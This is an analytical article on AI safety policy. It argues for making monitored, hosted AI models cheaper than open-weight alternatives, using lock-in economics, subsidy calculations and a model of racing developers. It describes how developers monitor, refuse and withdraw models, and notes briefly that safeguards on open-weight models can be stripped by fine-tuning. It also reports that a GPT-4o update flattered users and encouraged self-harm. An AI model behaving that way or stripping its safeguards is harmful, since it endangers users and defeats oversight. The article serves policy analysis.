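# Making the controllable option the cheapest one as an AI safety strategy

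## What it means to make the controllable option the cheapest

Making the controllable option the cheapest is a proposed strategy for AI safety. Governments, AI companies or both would take the kind of AI that someone can monitor, refuse and withdraw, and try to make it so cheap, convenient and well connected to other software that few people want anything else. The alternatives would stay legal.

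The main case is the choice between using a closed large language model and an open-weight one. A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it answers. With a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, the company keeps the weights on its own computers and answers requests over the internet, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call on another. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, have published weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them.

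### What counts as control

Control here means that someone other than the user has power over how a model is used. Whether the model behaves as its makers intended is a separate matter. Control has three parts. The controller can see who sends which requests and what the model returns, can refuse a request or a customer, and can withdraw something the user already has, whether a single account or a whole model.

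*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists measures available to a developer who hosts a model, and they fit easily under these headings. Monitoring, spotting anomalies and investigating abuse are ways of seeing; rate limits and updated safeguards are ways of refusing; and revoking access and discontinuing the model are ways of withdrawing. The developer can't apply any of these measures to a downloaded copy.

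A developer can withdraw a closed model after release, but not an open-weight one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month, because existing copies would keep working. A host can also move every user to a corrected version at once, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out, while the developer of an open-weight model can only offer the correction and hope that others adopt it.

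Developers can still monitor how people use downloaded models, but only indirectly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests watching for abuse on comparable hosted systems, checking modified versions that people post publicly, and building watermarks or fingerprints into the weights. These methods can reveal a type of misuse, but they rarely identify the person responsible and don't stop anyone. Developers also have little power to refuse particular uses, because users can switch off the filters that ship with an open-weight model and licence terms are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's models as a sign that such terms achieve little once the weights are public.

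### Who holds the weights, and who runs the hardware

The phrase "API or open weights" combines two separate questions: who holds the weights, and who runs the hardware. Many people who use an open-weight model never download it. They pay a third-party host, a company that runs other developers' open-weight models, for access through an API, just as they would use Claude. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates release (what a developer makes available) from access (what people need in order to use it). *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) similarly notes that the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it and the user are often different parties. The two questions give three cases.

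| | Closed and hosted | Open-weight, third-party host | Self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The developer | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone who downloads them |
| Who runs the hardware | The developer or its cloud partner | The hosting company | The user, on owned or rented machines |
| Who can see the use | The provider | The host, but not the developer | No model provider |
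| Who can refuse it | The provider | The host, though the customer can go elsewhere | Nobody, beyond filters the user can remove |
| Who can withdraw it | The provider, for all users | The host, for its own customers only | Nobody, for copies already downloaded |

A third-party host can keep logs, block requests and close accounts, just as OpenAI can with its own customers. But it cannot withdraw a model whose weights have been published, because a customer it turns away can try another host or download the weights. A policy that only makes hosting cheap, regardless of whose model is running, would therefore provide considerable visibility into how models are used but little ability to recall them.

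Self-hosting on rented machines still allows a little control, since the cloud company knows who pays the bill and can end the rental. Ansari reviews proposals that cloud companies should identify their customers as banks do, and notes that the idea suits training better than everyday use, because a training run is a long job for a large, identifiable customer, while everyday use consists of vast numbers of small requests, many of them automated.

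Closed weights do not guarantee control either. *Anthropic* (2026), an Axios report from April, describes a court filing in which Anthropic said that it had no visibility into its models, and no "kill switch" for them, once the Pentagon had deployed them. Anthropic had a reason to stress this, because it was contesting the Pentagon's claim that it interfered in how the military used its technology. Still, it is possible for a developer to keep a model's weights secret and be unable to see how the model is used.

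### Two sources of the idea

The supply side of the strategy comes from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which starts from the fact that a model is both information people can copy and a tool people can use. Publishing only some of the information does not separate good uses from bad ones. For example, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users who found substitute code online got the full chatbot, and the rest could not use it at all. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the model on its own servers and letting people use it there. The developer sets rules about who may use it and for what (use controls), and prevents users from altering or copying it to escape those rules (modification and reproduction controls). The leading example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved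 users reached through an API.

Structured access concerns what a developer can do with its own model. It does not explain why a user would accept the arrangement when a rival offers the weights for free. Shevlane did, however, want cloud interfaces to offer some of the benefits of open source, such as fine-tuning a model (training it further on one's own examples) and studying its inner workings. Shevlane also proposed a shared hub that would host models for laboratories too small to run their own service.

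In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, described a strategic dilemma he called the deployment problem. A developer on the verge of very powerful AI may cause a disaster by deploying it too early, but if it waits, someone less careful may deploy first. Part of his answer was to spread safe systems quickly and widely, through ordinary commerce as well as through governments. Safe systems in general use could find and patch the security holes that dangerous systems would exploit, and would leave those systems fewer ways to earn money. Access to safe systems could also reward states that accept monitoring. On this view, the market share of safe AI is itself a form of protection. Karnofsky did not expect normal commercial incentives to produce this outcome. He also thought the protection was limited where attack is much easier than defence, because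 a few dangerous systems could then do catastrophic damage however many safe ones surround them.

### The levers

A user who compares a hosted model with a self-hosted one of similar quality weighs more than two prices. Let *p* be the price of the hosted model, *s* the subsidy, *k* what the control itself costs the user (exposed data, refused requests, the risk of losing access), and *q* the full cost of self-hosting, including the effort. The user picks the hosted model when

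*p* − *s* + *k* < *q*.

A lower price works through *s*, as when cloud companies give new customers free credits. The subsidy needed depends on *q*, which varies enormously with model size. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model required at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors, while a small version of DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer.

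Defaults save people effort because a default is what they get if they make no choice, such as an assistant that comes switched on in their office software. Self-hosting also has defaults. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes how programs for running models at home have built-in functions for fetching them from Hugging Face, the main public library of models, which makes that company close to an "obligatory passage point". Someone who wanted to make new downloads harder could start there.

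A product has network effects when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Outside developers build applications on a popular API, those applications attract more users, and each connection to other software makes it harder to leave. Better quality can also attract users as a lower price would, at least those who need the best model available. The essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that closed models have been about six months ahead of open-weight ones for several years.

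The remaining method is to raise *q*, making the alternative more expensive. Taxes, legal liability, and limiting downloads of the most capable models to vetted researchers would all do this. Technical safeguards would too, but Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard in an open-weight model, so tamper resistance can only make harmful changes take more work.

The cost *k* resembles what AI researchers call the safety tax, the extra cost or lost performance of the safer way of building or using AI. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two responses, finding ways to pay the tax and reducing it. A subsidy is a way to pay the tax, while better privacy protection and fewer mistaken refusals reduce it, and their benefits last after the subsidy ends.

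Small subsidies can also do harm. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modelled racing developers who divide their computing power between performance and safety. Where better performance made safety substantially harder to achieve, cheaper computing for one developer at first lowered the chance of a safe outcome, because its rivals were still in the race. A subsidy large enough that rivals could barely compete raised that chance towards certainty. The study models developers, not users, so its results don't directly show who would choose a hosted model, but they are a reason to doubt that half the subsidy would bring half the benefit.

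Unlike all of these, prohibition requires finding and punishing the people who disobey. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* similarly contrasts mandates and penalties for developers with rewards such as tax credits and government purchasing. One argument for rewards is political. *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes an open letter supporting open weights from more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. It concludes that campaigning for a pre-emptive ban would use up safety advocates' goodwill and fail anyway.

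Another argument is that bans push use out of sight. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools against the rules. The companies running any hosted tools could still see that use even when employers could not, which suggests that people can break a ban for convenience and still be monitored. Gomes expects that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more activity open to audit than restriction alone, though people determined to evade oversight would still leave. This is close to the full strategy, but Gomes doesn't estimate how much more activity would stay open to audit, and prefers safeguards built into the chips.

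### Five conditions

The strategy can reduce risk only if users respond to price and effort. There must be enough marginal users, who are so close to indifferent between the options that a modest change in *s* or *q* would change their choice. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company, for example, would not switch at any likely price.

Users must also stay when the subsidy ends. Whether they do depends on switching costs, meaning the money, time or risk involved in changing supplier. High switching costs may cause lock-in, where users stay even though a rival would suit them better if switching were free. If users already use several suppliers at once (multi-homing), the subsidy may have produced only a period of low prices.

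The hosted option must actually be monitored, because a cheap host that keeps no records and refuses nobody would attract users without adding any control. Ansari examined twenty mechanisms for overseeing AI in use, and fifteen rely on technology that at least one major provider already runs commercially. But Ansari's rating covers only whether the technology exists, and it assumes a cooperative deployer and a user of low or medium skill. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

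The users most likely to do harm have the most to lose from being watched, so their *k* is the highest and a subsidy is least likely to move them to the controllable option. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a related case, in which a developer withholds a dangerous capability. Each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ, so the chance of having one by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). The baseline uses assumed rather than measured values of λ, 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, about 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. Almost no opportunists would have one, because they lack the skill and money to look for it, so control holds them back most.

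That is encouraging for the strategy only up to a point. Commey's opportunists are stuck because they can't get the model, but if a hosted model is merely cheaper, opportunists can still download a model and run it themselves. They stay under control because the hosted model is convenient, and a single refused request may be enough to make them switch.

Finally, the controller must not use its power in ways that drive users to defect, which here means leaving the controllable option, or building a substitute for it, because of the control or the fear of it. Solaiman and colleagues list surveillance of sensitive data and models that change without notice among the drawbacks of hosted access. *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes the larger fear as a choice between living as "free yeomen" and as "corporate serfs". Shevlane responded to such worries that governments or independent bodies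 could set the rules of access, so companies need not hold the power, and that releasing the weights lets people use a model freely but gives them no say in how others use it. This may not reassure a state that expects a foreign supplier to cut it off. Avoiding defection also conflicts with the need for real monitoring, because closer monitoring and more frequent refusals raise *k* for everyone, including the great majority whom there was no reason to watch.

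## Economic theory: when a subsidy creates lock-in

The cost of the strategy depends on whether users stay with hosted models after the subsidy ends. If they do, a government or company has to pay for only a few years. Otherwise, it has to pay for as long as it wants to keep them. Users might stay because other people use the same models (network effects) or because moving away from the models they already use would take money or effort (switching costs). Economists have studied both effects since the 1980s.

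### How early adoption tips a market

The best-known model of lock-in comes from the economist Brian Arthur, who circulated it as *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) and published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). People choose one after another between two technologies that both improve as more people adopt them. In its simplest form, the payoff from either technology is

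own preference + *g* × number of people who have already adopted it,

where *g* is how much each earlier adopter adds. There are two equally common kinds of people, one with a natural preference for each technology, and they arrive in random order. Each takes whichever technology has the higher payoff at that moment and keeps it for good.

Suppose that the choosers are firms, the technologies are hosted and open-weight models, and *g* is 1. With invented numbers, the payoffs might be:

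| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that values convenience | 10 + firms already on hosted models | 7.5 + firms already on open-weight models |
| Firm that values privacy | 7.5 + firms already on hosted models | 10 + firms already on open-weight models |

Suppose the first five firms to choose are a convenience firm, a privacy firm and then three more convenience firms. Each chooses the kind of model it prefers, so hosted models lead by four to one. The next privacy firm would get 7.5 + 4 = 11.5 from a hosted model and 10 + 1 = 11 from an open-weight one, so it chooses the hosted model despite preferring open weights. That widens the lead, so every later firm of either kind also chooses a hosted model. If three privacy firms had come first instead, the next convenience firm would have got 10 from a hosted model and 7.5 + 3 = 10.5 from an open-weight one, so it and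 every later firm would have chosen open weights.

Here either technology locks in once it leads by three choices. Until then the lead moves up and down at random, like the count of heads minus tails in repeated coin tosses, and on average it takes nine choices to reach three. The winner needn't be the better technology. Someone who knew every payoff but not the order in which adopters arrived couldn't have predicted which technology would win.

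If a government subsidy adds 1 to the value of hosted models, they need a lead of only two to lock in the market, while open-weight models now need a lead of four. This raises the chance that hosted models win from one half to two thirds. A subsidy above 2.5 makes this outcome certain, because even privacy firms then prefer hosted models from the start.

The total cost of the subsidy depends heavily on when it starts. Suppose the next firms to arrive are all privacy firms, and the government pays each one just enough to choose a hosted model. If no firm has chosen yet, the government pays 2.5, then 1.5, then 0.5, for a total of 4.5. Hosted models then lead by three, which is enough for later firms to choose them without a subsidy. If open-weight models already lead by ten, the first payment is 12.5 and each later one is smaller by 1, so the government must pay thirteen firms a total of 84.5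 before it can stop. Arthur likewise concluded that a small subsidy won't revive a technology that has fallen well behind, while a large one swings the whole market and drives out the leader.

Whether any of this applies to AI depends on *g*. Hosted models gain from adoption when outside developers connect their tools to a popular API, but open-weight models have their own network effect. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a Hugging Face count from August 2026 of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen, the open-weight model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Arthur also found that both technologies can survive if the gains from adoption run out. If popularity makes a technology worse, as when hydroelectric power runs short of good dam sites, the market doesn't tip. This could be true of hosted models while chips are scarce, if more customers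 mean slower answers and tighter usage limits.

The adopters in Arthur's model don't look ahead. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of this literature, points out that adopters who do can strengthen an early lead if they expect everyone else to follow the leader. They can also undo the lead if they can agree to move together, and large buyers are especially good at starting such a move. A government could therefore have more influence than its share of spending suggests by moving its own offices onto hosted models or off them.

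### Owners who can pay for early customers

Nobody owns the technologies in Arthur's model, so nobody can sell one below cost to get it started. Katz and Shapiro (1986), in *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities*, added owners, or "sponsors". A sponsor can lose money on early customers because it expects to recover the loss from later ones. The developer of a closed model is in this position, but a company that hosts someone else's open-weight model is not, because customers it attracted at a loss could later buy the same model from another host.

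An example based on Farrell and Klemperer's restatement of the theory shows how a technology can win even if it costs more to supply. Two equally large groups of customers buy in turn. A hosted model costs 6 per customer to supply each time, and an open-weight model costs 5 and sells at cost. The later group would pay 3 more per customer to use the same technology as the early group. If the early group chose the hosted model, its owner can charge the later group up to 8, which is the rival's price of 5 plus the extra 3, and make a profit of 2 per customer. The owner can therefore afford to sell to the early group at just under 5, a loss of about 1 per customer, and so win both groups.

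In general, the sponsor wins if its total cost over the two periods is less than its rival's total cost plus the network benefit. In this example, the sponsor's cost is 12 and the rival's cost plus the network benefit is 13. Private companies can therefore make the controllable option cheap for a time without public money if they expect to charge more later.

But open weights sometimes have a sponsor too. Alibaba publishes the weights of Qwen models and also charges customers for running them, as Xu and colleagues describe. A state that funds open-weight models to spread them would also be a sponsor. When both sponsors can sell below cost and both stay in the market, later costs count double, because a later cost advantage raises one sponsor's reward for winning early customers and lowers the other's by the same amount. The sponsor that expects lower later costs can therefore afford a deeper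 discount early on. With the costs above, the total is 6 + 2 × 6 = 18 for the hosted model and 5 + 2 × 5 = 15 for the open-weight model, so the hosted model now loses.

*An Experimental Market with Network Effects and One Sponsored Seller* (2003) tested the theory in a laboratory market with two sellers and two groups of buyers who chose in turn. The results gave the theory mixed support overall, although the buyers behaved much as predicted.

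### Low prices first, high prices later

Switching costs can keep a customer with a supplier even when other people's choices don't affect that customer. In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, two identical firms compete for one customer over two periods. Supplying the customer costs a firm *c*₁ in the first period and *c*₂ in the second, and changing supplier costs the customer *x*. Neither firm can promise its future price.

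In the second period, the firm that made the first sale can charge *c*₂ + *x*, because its rival can't go below *c*₂ and the customer would have to pay *x* to switch. Both firms foresee this later profit of *x*, so their competition for the customer in the first period drives the price down to *c*₁ − *x*. If the cost is 10 in each period and *x* is 4, the customer pays 6 and then 14. The total is 20, the same as without switching costs, so a low price followed by a high one doesn't by itself show that anyone has been cheated.

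That reassuring result depends on both sellers behaving the same way. Suppose the alternative is an open-weight model that many hosts sell for 9 in each period. The provider of the hosted model can now charge at most 9 + 4 = 13 in the second period, so it must charge at least 7 in the first to cover its total costs of 20. A customer who looks only at today's price chooses the hosted model, since 7 is less than 9. A customer who looks ahead compares the totals for both periods, 20 and 18, and chooses the open-weight model. Because they expect to overpay by 4 later, an early discount benefits them only if it is more than 4.

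A subsidy attracts customers with a low price today, but the lock-in it is supposed to create gives the provider a reason to raise the price later, which is a serious problem for the strategy. States and large firms with purchasing departments see this most clearly, so the discount would work best on customers who don't think about future prices.

Farrell and Klemperer note that a seller can exploit locked-in customers by lowering quality instead of raising the price. A provider of hosted AI could keep customers' data for longer, refuse more requests, or retire a model that a customer's product depends on. Each of these raises the cost of control, *k*, after the customer has become dependent. A firm that fears stricter control in future will discount the subsidy just as it would if it feared a price rise.

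Another difficulty arises when a provider must charge old and new customers the same price. A provider with many locked-in customers, which Farrell and Klemperer call a "fat cat", earns more by keeping its price high than by competing for new ones, so smaller rivals can undercut it. In a fast-growing market such as AI, a hosted provider could keep nearly all its existing customers and still lose most of the new ones to open-weight hosts.

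Introductory offers also attract people who never meant to stay. For example, a start-up that moves from one cloud company's free credits to the next is a monitored user only while the credits last.

### Promises that make the low price believable

A contract meant to protect locked-in customers can be worse than none if it fixes future prices but leaves quality open, because the seller will then exploit them by lowering quality, which may be more wasteful than raising prices. An AI provider that wanted customers to trust its low price would therefore also have to commit to privacy terms, stable rules about what it refuses, and long notice before it withdraws a model. The last two commitments limit the powers that make the option controllable. The provider could keep the power to act quickly against serious misuse and give up the power to change terms for ordinary customers, but it would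 have to define serious misuse in advance.

Another commitment is to license a second source, a competitor that supplies the same product, so that customers can switch at no cost if either company raises its price. For a closed model, this would mean letting several cloud companies host it. The model stays controllable only if every host applies the same monitoring and refusals. Otherwise, customers turned away by one host will go to the least strict one.

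In later work by Katz and Shapiro, as summarised by the economics teaching site Living Economics, a sponsor can indirectly commit to competitive future prices by opening its system to independent suppliers of complementary products. An AI provider could do this by publishing a stable interface that anyone may make tools for. It could also build a reputation for treating old and new customers alike, which customers can easily check.

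In principle, a provider could remove customers' fear of choosing a service that few others join by promising to charge very little if the service stayed small and more if it became popular. Farrell and Klemperer find that sellers rarely offer such contracts. The seller risks a large loss if few people join, and very low prices can attract people who take the product but hardly use it.

Most of these promises are difficult to use here because they also make it easier for users to leave. A second source lowers the switching cost that was meant to keep users after the subsidy ended. The strategy would work best if users could move freely between monitored hosts but still found it expensive to switch to self-hosting. In practice, it is hard to lower the cost of switching between hosts without also lowering the cost of moving to self-hosting.

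### Several suppliers and compatible interfaces

Two hosted models are compatible for a customer if the customer's software can send the same request to either one and use the answer. The software will generally work with an open-weight model too, if the model's host uses the same format. This compatibility weakens each of the results above.

In Arthur's model, it means that every adopter of either technology adds to the value of both. The number of earlier adopters therefore adds the same amount to each option and doesn't affect the choice. The privacy firm compares 7.5 plus that number with 10 plus that number and chooses open weights, whatever earlier firms did. The market divides according to firms' preferences, and a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect.

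In the sponsored market, later customers no longer pay extra to join the early ones. The owner of the hosted model can charge them at most 5, which is less than its cost of 6, so it has no future profit to fund an early discount. With switching costs, if *x* is close to zero, the price is roughly *c*₁ at first and *c*₂ later, so customers get no early discount and are not locked in afterward.

Multi-homing has a similar but weaker effect. A firm that already uses both a hosted model and an open-weight one has done most of the work of learning them, and can shift tasks between them as prices change. Someone who moves away from a popular network also loses less if they can still use it for some things. In the early American telephone industry, for example, the Bell company refused to connect its network to those of independent companies, so some customers subscribed to both.

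Multi-homing is a problem for AI safety because a firm could send 95% of its work to a hosted model and use its own model for the 5% that the hosted provider refuses or that the firm doesn't want anyone to see. The strategy would look successful if measured by market share, even though the hosted provider couldn't monitor or block that 5%.

A provider that wanted to preserve lock-in could deliberately make its interface incompatible or demand exclusive contracts. Farrell and Klemperer expect large firms to resist compatibility because it removes the advantage of their size. They conclude that companies probably choose incompatibility too often, and they favour public policy that leans towards compatibility. A government that pursued lock-in for safety would therefore be acting against the advice its competition authority would receive. In past standards wars, strong positions have also eroded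 without a policy favouring compatibility.

### What it costs to hold one firm

To illustrate the size of subsidy involved, suppose a firm uses 10 billion tokens (the pieces of words that language models read and write) a month. A hosted closed model costs it $2.00 per million tokens, or $20,000 a month. An open-weight model that does the job equally well costs $0.25 per million, or $2,500 a month. Switching would save $17,500 a month, so if the move cost $100,000 in engineering and testing, the firm would recover that in 5.7 months.

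Whether the firm moves depends on how far ahead it plans. Over twelve months, moving would save it $210,000 at a cost of $100,000, so a subsidy must total at least $110,000 over that period to keep it from moving. For a firm that plans *H* months ahead, the monthly subsidy must be at least $17,500 − $100,000/*H*.

| How far ahead the firm looks | Subsidy per million tokens | Subsidy per month | Total over the period |
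|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5.7 months | None | None | None |
| 12 months | $0.92 | $9,167 | $110,000 |
| 24 months | $1.33 | $13,333 | $320,000 |
| 36 months | $1.47 | $14,722 | $530,000 |

After twelve months of payments, the firm still hasn't spent the $100,000 and the gap is still $17,500 a month, so it faces the same choice and leaves if the subsidy stops. The subsidy could end without losing the firm only if something changed during the subsidised period, such as staff getting to know one model well or the firm connecting that model to more of its other software.

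The gap grows with use, while much of the switching cost is fixed. At the same $100,000 cost, a firm that used 100 billion tokens a month would recover it in about seventeen days, while one that used a billion would need almost five years. Large users are therefore the most expensive to keep and are likely to leave soonest. Someone who uses 100 million tokens a month would save only $175 a month by switching, so price hardly matters to them. They are more likely to leave over a refused request or a privacy concern.

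Several things could change these figures. If the hosted model's better answers are worth an extra $17,500 a month to the firm, the firm needs no subsidy. If the firm values the privacy it gives up at $3,000 a month, the subsidy must rise by that amount. The switching cost may also fall as AI tools can do more of the engineering. If it fell to $20,000, the firm would recover it in little more than a month, and a subsidy would have to cover most of the price gap even for a firm that planned only a year ahead. Actual price gaps vary widely between models.

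### When the provider changes its terms

The calculation above holds the provider's price fixed, but a provider that learns of a subsidy can raise its price and keep some of the money. Xu and colleagues (revised November 2026) model this. In their study, an established developer sells access to its AI model. A second company, the deployer, adapts the model for an application, such as a coding assistant, and sells that to users. In the second of two periods, a rival developer arrives with a cheap alternative.

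The established developer chooses a high or a low fee, and also how open to be. Openness here is a matter of degree. It runs from good documentation and tools for adapting a hosted model to downloadable weights. Greater openness makes the model easier to adapt, which increases use and revenue. But published tools and methods also make it easier for the deployer to adapt the rival's model later. Working in the other direction, the deployer learns from experience how to get the best out of the established model, and this knowledge doesn't transfer to the rival. That experience is the source of lock-in. At equal second-period fees, the deployer stays if

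strength of learning × use in the first period ≥ openness in the first period.

Cheap access in the first period increases use, which helps the developer keep the deployer. With the parameter values from one illustration by Xu and colleagues and a learning strength of 0.2, a developer that charges the high fee keeps the deployer only if openness is at most 0.33 on a scale that goes up to 1.5. At the low fee, the limit is 0.82.

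The developer's strategy depends on the strength of learning. If learning is weak, the developer charges the high fee, opens up fully, and lets the deployer leave in the second period ("Harvest"). If learning is somewhat stronger, the developer keeps the high fee but restricts openness so that the deployer stays ("Defend"). If learning is stronger still, the developer charges the low fee to build up use, and can then be more open without losing the deployer ("Dominate"). In the same illustration, the developer switches strategies at learning strengths of about 0.19 and 0.24.

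Of the three, "Dominate" is the closest to what advocates of the controllable option want, because access is cheap and the customer stays. But Xu and colleagues find that subsidizing the deployer's use of the model may lead a developer to switch from "Dominate" to "Defend". The developer then raises its fee by more than the subsidy and becomes less open. Even with the subsidy, the deployer pays more than before and adapts the model less, and society is worse off even before counting the subsidy's cost. The effect is this large partly because Xu and colleagues assume that the developer can choose between only two fees, so when it gives up the low one it must jump all the way to the high one.

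A small subsidy can also move the developer from "Defend" to "Harvest", which benefits both developers, the deployer and the users. But the subsidy then fails to preserve the lock-in that the control strategy relies on, because under "Harvest" the deployer switches to the rival in the second period. Whether this reduces control depends on the rival. A second closed provider could still monitor the deployer, but no provider could do so if the deployer moved to self-hosting.

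Forced openness can backfire too. Suppose a law requires full openness from a developer that was following "Dominate". The developer can no longer keep the deployer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee and raises it immediately. The higher fee can reduce early use by more than the openness increases it. This "openness trap" may disappear if deployers can take their experience with them when they change models, because low fees are then less effective at keeping them even without the law.

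The model omits important factors by assuming that the deployer considers only its current profit, the two developers' AI models are equally capable, and nobody values monitoring or freedom from it. Still, the result about subsidies requires only that the provider can change its terms. A government could guard against this by fixing the price as a condition of the subsidy, or by paying only for use at or below an agreed fee. The provider could still cut quality or openness unless the conditions covered those too.

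### Cheaper computing and the safety tax

A government could also give developers cheap computing power. This might make hosted models cheaper for users, but it would affect how carefully developers build them. The race model of Jensen and colleagues shows when this effect is good and when it is bad.

A developer that spends an amount *u* of computing power on performance and an amount *v* on safety gets

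performance = *B* × *u*^β

safety = *A* × *v*^α ÷ performance^θ.

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each task, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with more computing. The last term, θ, defines the safety tax precisely as how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If θ is 1, a 10% gain in performance lowers safety by about 9% unless the developer spends more on safety. If θ is zero, there is no tax. θ can be negative if customers will only buy products that are both capable and safe, as they might with self-driving cars.

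Safety is the odds that a developer causes no disaster, so a value of 9 means a nine-in-ten chance of causing none. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 only if there is no disaster, and every developer loses *d* if there is one. Every developer also pays for the computing it uses. In the main version any developer can cause a disaster, and in another only the winner can.

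The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no developer could do better by changing only its own spending. Jensen and colleagues couldn't find a formula for it, so they had a computer start from a guess and let each developer respond to the others repeatedly until none wanted to change. They tested their conclusions about the model at many parameter values but did not prove them.

When all developers are alike and pay the same price, cheaper computing makes a disaster less likely only if θ is smaller than α/β. This is because doubling both kinds of spending multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(α − θβ), which is greater than 1 only if θ is below α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1. If θ is 0.5, doubling both kinds of spending raises the odds by about 19%. If θ is 1.5, it lowers them by about 16%, because the extra performance creates more danger than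 the extra safety work removes. A 90% chance of avoiding disaster would rise to about 91.5% in the first case and fall to about 88% in the second.

Nobody knows the true value of θ for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues cite some research in which safety measures improved with scale about as much as performance did, but they acknowledge that there is far less evidence about safety than about performance. A government that subsidised computing for everyone would therefore be unsure even of the direction of the effect.

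A subsidy large enough to end the race frees the favoured developer to spend on safety. The effect of a smaller subsidy depends on who receives it. When the safety tax is fairly high, helping the more productive developer is better because it reduces the pressure on the leader, whereas helping a laggard narrows the gap and encourages both to cut corners. In Jensen and colleagues' example, subsidising nobody is best at very high values of θ.

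In the model, subsidising the more careful developer improves safety only in some cases. If one developer believes safety is difficult, its rival thinks it is almost effortless, and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the first. If their beliefs are closer, the same subsidy can increase the risk of a disaster, because the rival takes more risks to catch up and the careful developer can't fully compensate. If the careful developer is instead the one that expects a disaster to be worse, it is often safer to subsidise its competitor. The careful developer will hold to its standards anyway, while the competitor is under less pressure to take risks once it has a lead.

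These results apply to any plan to make the controllable option cheap by supporting a favoured company. The politically likely version is a moderate subsidy to a company somewhat safer than its rivals, and that is also the version with the least certain effect. The model also assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. But if a government paid people to use hosted models, the winner would gain more customers, which might intensify the race.

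Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone isn't an especially promising way to improve safety. Subsidies with conditions, such as a discount for developers who pass a safety audit, are "probably much better", though the model doesn't test them. Without conditions, a developer can use the same discounted chips for safety research or for a more powerful model, so an auditor would have to see how the developer used them. Similarly, a user subsidy would pay only for use that a provider can show it monitored and was able to refuse.

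## Standards wars and platforms: how durable commercial lock-in has been

In theory, an early lead can lock in a market permanently. The histories of keyboards, video recorders, operating systems and phones show how long such leads have lasted and what ended them. They also show that a product can stay standard long after its supplier has lost any power over its users. This matters because the strategy requires both popularity and control to last.

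Case histories are limited evidence. Economists choose them for their striking outcomes, and few people write about an early leader that soon lost to something better. Each market also ran only once, and nobody assigned prices or licences at random. A case can show that a mechanism worked at least once, how large a rival's advantage it held back, and how many years it took, but not how often lock-in happens. David (1985) accepted in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that a single story doesn't establish "how much of the world works this way".

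### The QWERTY keyboard

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, spent six years improving a typewriter whose type bars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. He rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams and arrived at a layout close to today's QWERTY. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873, but by 1880 there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rivals soon sold typewriters without type bars. Two of these machines, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of typewriters without type bars began to offer QWERTY as well.

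David's explanation starts in the late 1880s, when touch typing began to spread. Typists first learned it on Remington's layout. A typewriter was more useful to an office that could hire people who knew its keyboard, and typists gained more from learning the keyboard that most offices owned. Trained typists found it hard to relearn, and employers had little reason to pay for retraining because a typist could take the new skill to another firm. Manufacturers, however, could change their keys cheaply, so they adapted their machines to typists' habits.

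David concluded that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". His main evidence was a wartime US Navy trial of a keyboard that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. According to the Navy's report, the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). *Typing Errors* (1996), their article for a general audience in *Reason*, explains the flaws in the Navy trial and compares it with later trials.

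| Trial | Typists who switched to Dvorak | Typists who stayed on QWERTY |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 14 typists went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours | 18 typists improved by 28% from 29 words a minute |
| General Services Administration, 1950s | 10 typists needed more than 100 hours to regain their old speed | 10 matched typists then improved faster than the Dvorak group |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 6 typists were 2.6% faster after 104 hours | No comparison group |
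| Oregon State University, 1978 | Typists reached up to 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours | No comparison group |

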